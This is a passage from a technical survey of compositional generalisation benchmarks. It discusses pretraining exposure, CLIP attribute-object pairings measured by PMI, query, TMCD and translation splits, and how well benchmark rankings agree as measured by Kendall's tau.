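Replacing "hedgehog" does not control which sentence structures a model sees in pretraining. Kim and colleagues point out that keeping deeper nesting out of pretraining would require removing every sentence with three or more nested prepositional phrases. Jabbar and colleagues suspected that T5 had seen the modified subjects missing from ReCOGS during pretraining.

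However, exposure to structures has been less useful than exposure to words. On the unmodified COGS, where T5 can use anything it learned in pretraining, Kim and colleagues list structural scores of 5.3 per cent for the base size and between 0 and 0.6 per cent for three larger ones. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* reads each sentence with BERT, which was pretrained on ordinary text that must contain many subjects like "the cat on the mat". It still got no such subjects right in any of its ten runs. These low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because uncontrolled exposure would be expected to raise scores.

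### Pairings in image captions

The same problem affects models that learn from captioned images, such as CLIP, which learns to match each image with its caption. A benchmark might test whether CLIP matches a photograph with "a black dog and a white cat" or "a white dog and a black cat". Both captions contain the same words, so the model has to connect each colour with the right animal.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined whether high scores on such benchmarks reflect new pairings of attribute and object or familiar ones. They first made a synthetic dataset for which they knew which pairings each model had seen. All nine versions of CLIP became less accurate as the pairings went from fully seen to partly unseen to fully unseen.

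For existing benchmarks, they used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the training data. In the attribute test of the ARO benchmark, 79.8 per cent of the correct captions overlapped with COCO's pairings, compared with only 41.8 per cent of the wrong ones, which swap the attributes. A model could therefore do well by choosing the more familiar caption, without working out what the image shows.

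Peng and colleagues removed this shortcut by keeping only the items in which either all or none of the pairings occur in COCO, which changed the ranking of the models. Only 1.2 per cent of the benchmark's items have no pairings from COCO, so it barely tests new pairings. Models were also less accurate on unseen pairings in two other benchmarks, though those results were noisier.

COCO is an imperfect stand-in, because CLIP models are pretrained on far larger collections. Some pairings that count as unseen may have appeared in pretraining, and the measured drop would then probably be too small. But COCO is a sensible choice for comparing recent methods. The best CLIP variants compared in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) were all fine-tuned on COCO and averaged 56 to 58 per cent on compositional benchmarks, against 52 per cent for the original CLIP. At least five of those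 benchmarks take their images from COCO or from Visual Genome, another image collection, so some of the gain may come from familiar material.

Pairings can also be common or rare rather than simply seen or unseen. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted pairs of words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. To separate the frequency of a pair from the frequencies of its words, they used pointwise mutual information:

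PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Suppose "broom" occurs in one caption in a thousand and "dog" in one in a hundred. By chance, they would occur together in one caption in 100,000. If they occur together in one in 10,000, the ratio of actual to chance frequency is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. If they occur together in one in a million, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is about −2.3. Common words can form a rare pair, just as atoms with matched frequencies can form compounds with very different frequencies.

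Qu and Xie generated images for 200,000 pairs of objects and tested whether CLIP could identify one of the two objects. Accuracy rose with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 points higher for the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the lowest. This gap was only slightly smaller in larger CLIP models, falling from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

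Because the image generator might have drawn unusual pairs badly, Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs. The correlation was lower, at 0.75, but a gap of 10 points remained. Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs reduced this gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated images. The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two sets of questions about images.

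### What a tester can still do

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and design the test by searching its pretraining data. *CREPE* (2023) provides separate test sets for models trained on three known image collections, with combinations that are seen or unseen in each. This only works if the data are public, and a different training collection requires a new test set. Searching for words is also much easier than searching for their grammatical roles. A simple search can find the string "bahufowu" in C4, but finding every "hedgehog" that is a grammatical object would require parsing a vast amount of text. Qu and Xie's counts have a similar limitation, since two words in a caption do not guarantee that both objects are in the picture. For a model like Llama 3, which Pruthi and colleagues tested on equivalent programs, researchers can control the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining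 data.

Invented words that are random enough need no such search, but they make every sentence harder. A tester should therefore include sentences that use the same words in familiar roles, as Kim and colleagues did, and compare scores on the two kinds of sentence. Sentence structures stay familiar when only the words are invented, so this method suits tests of lexical generalisation.

A tester who can reach a model only through prompts can define new operations in the prompt. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues tried a version of this with the grid puzzles of *COGITAO*. They gave each model five worked examples and asked it to transform another grid. The prompt either named the operations, as in "translate up" followed by "rotate 90", or used codes such as "t1" and "t2", whose meaning the model had to infer. The table gives correct answers out of 50 for the two strongest models.

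| Examples in the prompt | Tested on | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes | o3, names | o3, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations and pairs | Pair from the examples | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Single operations and pairs | New pair | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Pairs only | Pair from the examples | 35 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| Pairs only | New pair | 11 | 4 of 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Single operations and pairs | Longer new sequence | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |

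Both models did much worse on new pairs than on pairs from the examples. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues add that models generally do better with names than with codes, because names let them draw on their earlier training. Their figures only partly support this, since Gemini did better with names in four of the five rows but o3 did better with codes in four. With 50 prompts per setting and one attempt at each, small differences are weak evidence.

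When operations are named by codes, five examples may not determine what "t1" does, especially if it appears only in combination with another operation, so a wrong answer need not be a failure to compose. Renaming operations also does not make their combination new if the pretraining data often describe it in other words, such as rotating and then moving a shape. Random letter mappings, like those in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, would be safer, because a new random mapping is very unlikely to occur in any model's pretraining data. The prompt would have to state each mapping in full, which would make it longer but remove any doubt about what the operation does.

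Designers have full control over the training data only when they train a model from scratch. COGITAO measures how a model generalises from a specific set of training data, but nobody outside the companies that develop frontier models knows exactly what data those models learned from or how they were built. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues therefore treat their results with frontier models as a reference point. For the main experiments, they trained networks of about a million parameters on 100,000 examples each. The best network got 81.0 per cent right on familiar combinations but only 0.1 per cent on new pairs of operations, although training had included each operation both alone and in other pairs.

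That result is much easier to interpret than Gemini's 14 out of 50, but it concerns networks that have no use outside the experiment. A researcher can get somewhat closer to practice by pretraining a model on a known corpus, as Kim and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and removing the withheld combinations from the corpus first. A larger corpus costs more to search, filter and train on, and the model will still be far smaller than the ones people use.

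## Applying the control to natural text and comparing benchmarks

Designers have the most control over training data when they generate it themselves, but a model trained on that data learns an artificial language. People can express one meaning in many ways, and they use idioms and exceptions that generators leave out. The main objection to generated benchmarks is that a system could do well on them and still fail on sentences people write.

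Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, built NQG, a system that infers a grammar from pairs of inputs and outputs. It needed only 21 rules to cover 16,727 SCAN commands, and it scored 100 per cent on every SCAN split they tried, including the MCD splits. But it got only 1.3 per cent of a random test set right on Spider, which pairs questions that people wrote about databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language. The low score is due partly to the English questions and partly to SQL's complicated syntax, which suits NQG's method badly. On GeoQuery, which also has human questions but a simpler output notation, NQG scored 76.8 per cent on the standard split.

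Generated queries can also be too simple. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found that more than half of WikiSQL's queries follow the same pattern, looking up one column of one table under one condition. In all the human-written datasets they examined, the average query refers to more than one table.

Natural text has no record of the rules that produced it, so a researcher needs a substitute. Three methods take it from different places:

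| Method | Atoms | Compounds | Control of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query split | none defined | the whole query, with names masked | none |
| TMCD split | symbols in the output, such as "longest" and "river" | a symbol with its arguments, such as longest(river) | each occurs at least once in training |
| Europarl split | dictionary forms of words, and grammatical relations | two words and the relation between them | frequencies matched for about 8,000 atoms |

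### Withholding whole queries

Many questions ask for the same thing in different words. GeoQuery has 877 questions but only 246 distinct SQL queries once placeholders replace the names. If a researcher divides the questions at random, most test queries will also occur in training. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues therefore proposed the query split, which puts all the questions that share a query in the same set. It was the forerunner of CFQ's pattern splits.

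They also built a baseline that cannot compose. It picks a query from the training set and replaces the names in it. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of a sequence-to-sequence network that can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
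| ATIS (flights) | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Scholar (publications) | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic (publications) | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, the baseline beat the network on the usual split, so a good score there required no composition. On the query split, 675 of the network's 705 outputs matched other queries in the dataset except for the names. Academic, by contrast, has almost as many distinct queries as questions, so its two splits are nearly the same.

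The method depends on which queries count as the same. A query for the rivers that cross Florida and one for the cities in Alabama can have identical structures, but the query split treats them as different because they use different tables and columns. Masking the tables and columns too reduces GeoQuery's 246 queries to 98 patterns. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses this stricter masking for its splits.

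The output notation also matters. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms in GeoQuery's older notation. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues split ATIS and GeoQuery by logical form, scores hardly fell. They explain that these logical forms follow the wording more closely, so a logical form that is new in the test set may only reflect a new way of asking.

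Query splits do not control the parts of a query. Shaw and colleagues made such a split for Spider and found that 30.3 per cent of the test examples contained an atom absent from training. The base-sized T5 got 53.9 per cent of these right and 61.6 per cent of the others, so some of the split's difficulty seems to come from unfamiliar atoms.

### Taking the parts from the output

Shaw and colleagues adapted MCD splits to control the parts in data without a generator. Their target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits use only the target, which is the program the model has to output. Programs have a known syntax, so software can identify their parts even when a person wrote the question. TMCD uses the same compound divergence formula as CFQ.

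The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs in training. It then keeps making swaps that raise the compound divergence without breaking this condition. The table shows the result for GeoQuery, with the accuracy of the base-sized T5. A template split is the same as a query split.

| GeoQuery split | Test examples with an unseen atom | Compound divergence | T5 accuracy |
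|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3% | 0.03 | 92.9% |
| Template | 0.9% | 0.07 | 87.0% |
| Length | 4.3% | 0.17 | 39.1% |
| TMCD | 0% | 0.19 | 54.3% |

The control is much looser than the limit on atom divergence in CFQ. An atom that occurs once in training and often in the test satisfies the TMCD condition, which brings back the problem of rare words such as "hedgehog" in COGS. Of T5's 201 errors on the TMCD split, 53 per cent were on programs with an atom that occurred in only one training example. Rarity could have caused these errors, but the figure does not prove it, because T5 may also have got many such programs right.

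Other errors are more clearly linked to new combinations. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct output has "major" followed by "river", a sequence that never occurs in training. T5 instead followed "major" with "intersection", as 28 training outputs do. In 26 per cent of the errors, the correct symbol at the point of the first mistake had never followed the preceding two symbols in training.

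TMCD also does not control the English wording of the questions. A test question can contain a word or construction that appears in no training question, even if every symbol in its program appears in training. Researchers still use these splits, and *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) reports its GeoQuery results separately for each split instead of averaging them.

### Matching words in a translation corpus

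Translation has no formal output from which to take the parts, so Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) took them from the grammar of the English input in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*. They used Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings, and a program that marks the grammatical links between words, as Stanza does. In the phrase "workable solution", the atoms are "workable", "solution" and the relation between an adjective and its noun, and the three together form a compound.

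Random splits of such text do not match the atom distributions of the training and test sets well. With 200,000 training sentences and 30,000 test sentences, the atom divergence was 0.13, compared with 0.000 for a random split of CFQ. Natural language has many rare words, and a word that occurs only once cannot be in both sets. CFQ has few atoms and hardly any rare ones.

Moisio and colleagues excluded words with fewer than ten occurrences and the 200 most frequent words from the calculation, but kept them in the sentences. For the remaining atoms, they reached an atom divergence of 0.001 to 0.002 with a compound divergence of 1.0. These figures cover only part of each sentence, although they look better than those of any MCD split of CFQ. The test sentences still contain familiar combinations, including many that involve the most common words.

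They trained Transformers to translate from English and compared these splits with others with a compound divergence of only 0.10. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | Low compound divergence | High compound divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.23 | 50.12 | 0.92 |
| French | 60.11 | 57.13 | 0.95 |
| Greek | 57.05 | 53.77 | 0.94 |
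| Finnish | 50.48 | 48.30 | 0.96 |

The drop is consistent but far smaller than on CFQ, where the Transformer lost about 80 points on the MCD splits. The smaller drop does not show that translation models compose better, because a translation with one wrong phrase loses only a few points on this scale, while the exact-match metric used for CFQ gives no credit to an output with any error.

Sentence length probably did not cause the drop, because the test sentences averaged 17.6 words in the easier splits and 17.3 in the harder ones. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not conclusively shown that the splits measure composition. In natural text, the right translation of a new combination may be idiomatic and not follow from its parts, which CFQ rules out by design.

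Earlier translation benchmarks control the differences between training and test data less closely. ReaCT, which also consists of natural sentences, was not designed to control either compound or atom divergence. Measured the same way, it has a compound divergence of 0.90 but an atom divergence of 0.32, so unfamiliar words could explain many of the errors models make on it.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

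If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in mostly the same order. Developers often do not check this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed benchmark papers and found that 160 compared their results with those of similar benchmarks and 294 did not.

Shaw and colleagues saw signs in their results that benchmarks can rank systems differently. CGPS, the purpose-built system that solved SCAN's "jump" split, beat the base-sized T5 on SCAN's length split by 20.3 to 14.4 per cent, but lost to it on GeoQuery's length split by 39.1 to 9.3 per cent.

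In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained two LSTMs, a Transformer, T5, BART and Neural-BTG, a model designed for composition, on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. They then ranked the six approaches on 18 splits, four of which were random.

To compare rankings, they used concurrence, a measure from Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* Concurrence is the correlation between the approaches' results on two benchmarks. Sun and colleagues mainly used Kendall's rank correlation:

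τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is 1 if two benchmarks rank the approaches identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Six approaches form 15 pairs. The table gives the approaches' average scores, in per cent, on four of the splits.

| Approach | Spider, template | Spider, TMCD | GeoQuery, length | SCAN, length |
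|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 41.1 | 14.1 |
| BART | 21.6 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 0.7 |
| Transformer | 4.6 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 2.2 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Neural-BTG | 1.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 1.0 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 15.3 |

All six rank in the same order on the two Spider splits, so τ = 1 for these averages. On the two length splits, seven pairs are in the same order, seven are in the opposite order and one is tied on SCAN, so τ = 0. Sun and colleagues' own figures, which account for variation between training runs, are 0.88 and −0.09.

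Concurrence averaged 0.22 across all pairs of different splits. If there are no ties, this means that two splits rank on average about 39 per cent of the pairs of approaches, or almost six of the 15, in opposite orders. When Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself using different random seeds, the average was 0.76, or about two pairs in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues had treated values above 0.8 as high. Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 because even repeated runs did not reach 0.8 on average. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7.

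Average agreement was highest among splits of the two human-written datasets, at 0.54. It was 0.22 among splits of the generated datasets and 0.19 between splits of human-written and generated datasets.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

The benchmarks may disagree because they measure different abilities. Producing longer outputs, for example, may require something other than recombining familiar words, and a model could be good at only one of them. But the method of splitting does not determine on its own what a split measures. If it did, splits made by the same method should agree well even on different data. Their agreement averaged only 0.32, slightly below the 0.38 for different splits of the same dataset. Agreement among the length splits of the four datasets averaged 0.16.

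Confounds could also change the rankings, and there is good evidence that they do:

- Some approaches failed before composition became an issue. Neural-BTG got only 12.3 per cent right on SCAN's random split, where it confused left with right, and it made the same mistake on a harder split.
- Scoring affected the order. On Spider's random split, BART came last of the six under Sun and colleagues' exact match but third under Spider's official measure, which rejected many outputs of the networks without pretraining as invalid SQL.
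- Many SCAN scores were too low to rank. On its template split, T5 got 34.3 per cent and the others between 0 and 1.1 per cent. This split still passed the threshold with two Spider splits, although the order of five approaches depended on differences of about a point.

Sun and colleagues considered the last problem and found almost no correlation between how hard two splits were and how well they agreed (r = 0.026). This shows that low scores do not raise or lower agreement overall, but it does not make the order of five near-zero scores meaningful.

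Confounds also complicate the comparison of natural and generated data. Eight of the ten generated splits come from SCAN, so 44 of the 45 pairs among them involve SCAN. The low average may therefore reflect SCAN more than artificial language. COGS is also generated, yet it had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36.

The agreement among natural splits may in turn be due in large part to pretraining. T5 came first on all eight, so the splits agree on the order of at least five of the 15 pairs of approaches. If the other five approaches were in random order, τ would still average 0.33.

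Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that artificial data can produce similar rankings to natural text. They compared how question-answering benchmarks ranked 20 approaches when the training and test data came from the same distribution. The human-written benchmarks had concurrences between 0.69 and 0.94. Some tests made automatically by deleting a word from a text agreed with them about as well, as did a synthetic benchmark without natural language. The rankings on bAbI, a set of generated stories and questions, did not match. Liu and colleagues think a generated benchmark agrees with human-written ones only if it rewards skills that those also require.

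The third explanation is that six approaches are too few. If two rankings of n approaches are unrelated, τ has a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

which is about 0.35 for six. A single value of 0.22 is therefore no evidence that two splits agree or disagree. If every ranking were random, about four of the 153 pairs would still exceed 0.7 in single runs. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of testing persuasion, used 15 models and cites advice to use at least ten. The advice comes from Perlitz and colleagues, who developed software for comparing benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024).

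However, the six approaches kept much the same order when Sun and colleagues changed only the seed, so most of the disagreement between splits is real for these six. Other approaches might not show it, and averaging over 153 pairs does not reduce that uncertainty, because every pair uses the same six.

### Newer comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of compositional benchmarks using more approaches or current models. The closest large study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers other abilities, using results from 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other. A shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

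This supports the suspicion that a benchmark's design can affect rankings more than the ability it is supposed to measure does, and shows that high agreement between benchmarks can mislead. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), τ between mathematics benchmarks for language models ranges from about 0.62 to 0.99, but a model that is stronger at everything will lead on most tests, whatever they measure. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor from their rankings and suggest that future work should.

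The idea comes from a 1959 design in psychology that measures every ability with every method. GeoQuery and Spider already nearly fit this design, since Shaw and colleagues split both in the same four ways. A researcher could extend these splits to COGS and a version of SCAN with more verbs, and test at least ten modelling approaches that all do well on the random splits. The researcher would need to ignore harmless differences in notation when scoring, and should report results relative to each approach's score on the random split. If length splits still ranked the approaches differently from TMCD splits, in the same way on every dataset, that would be good reason to think the two kinds of split measure different abilities.
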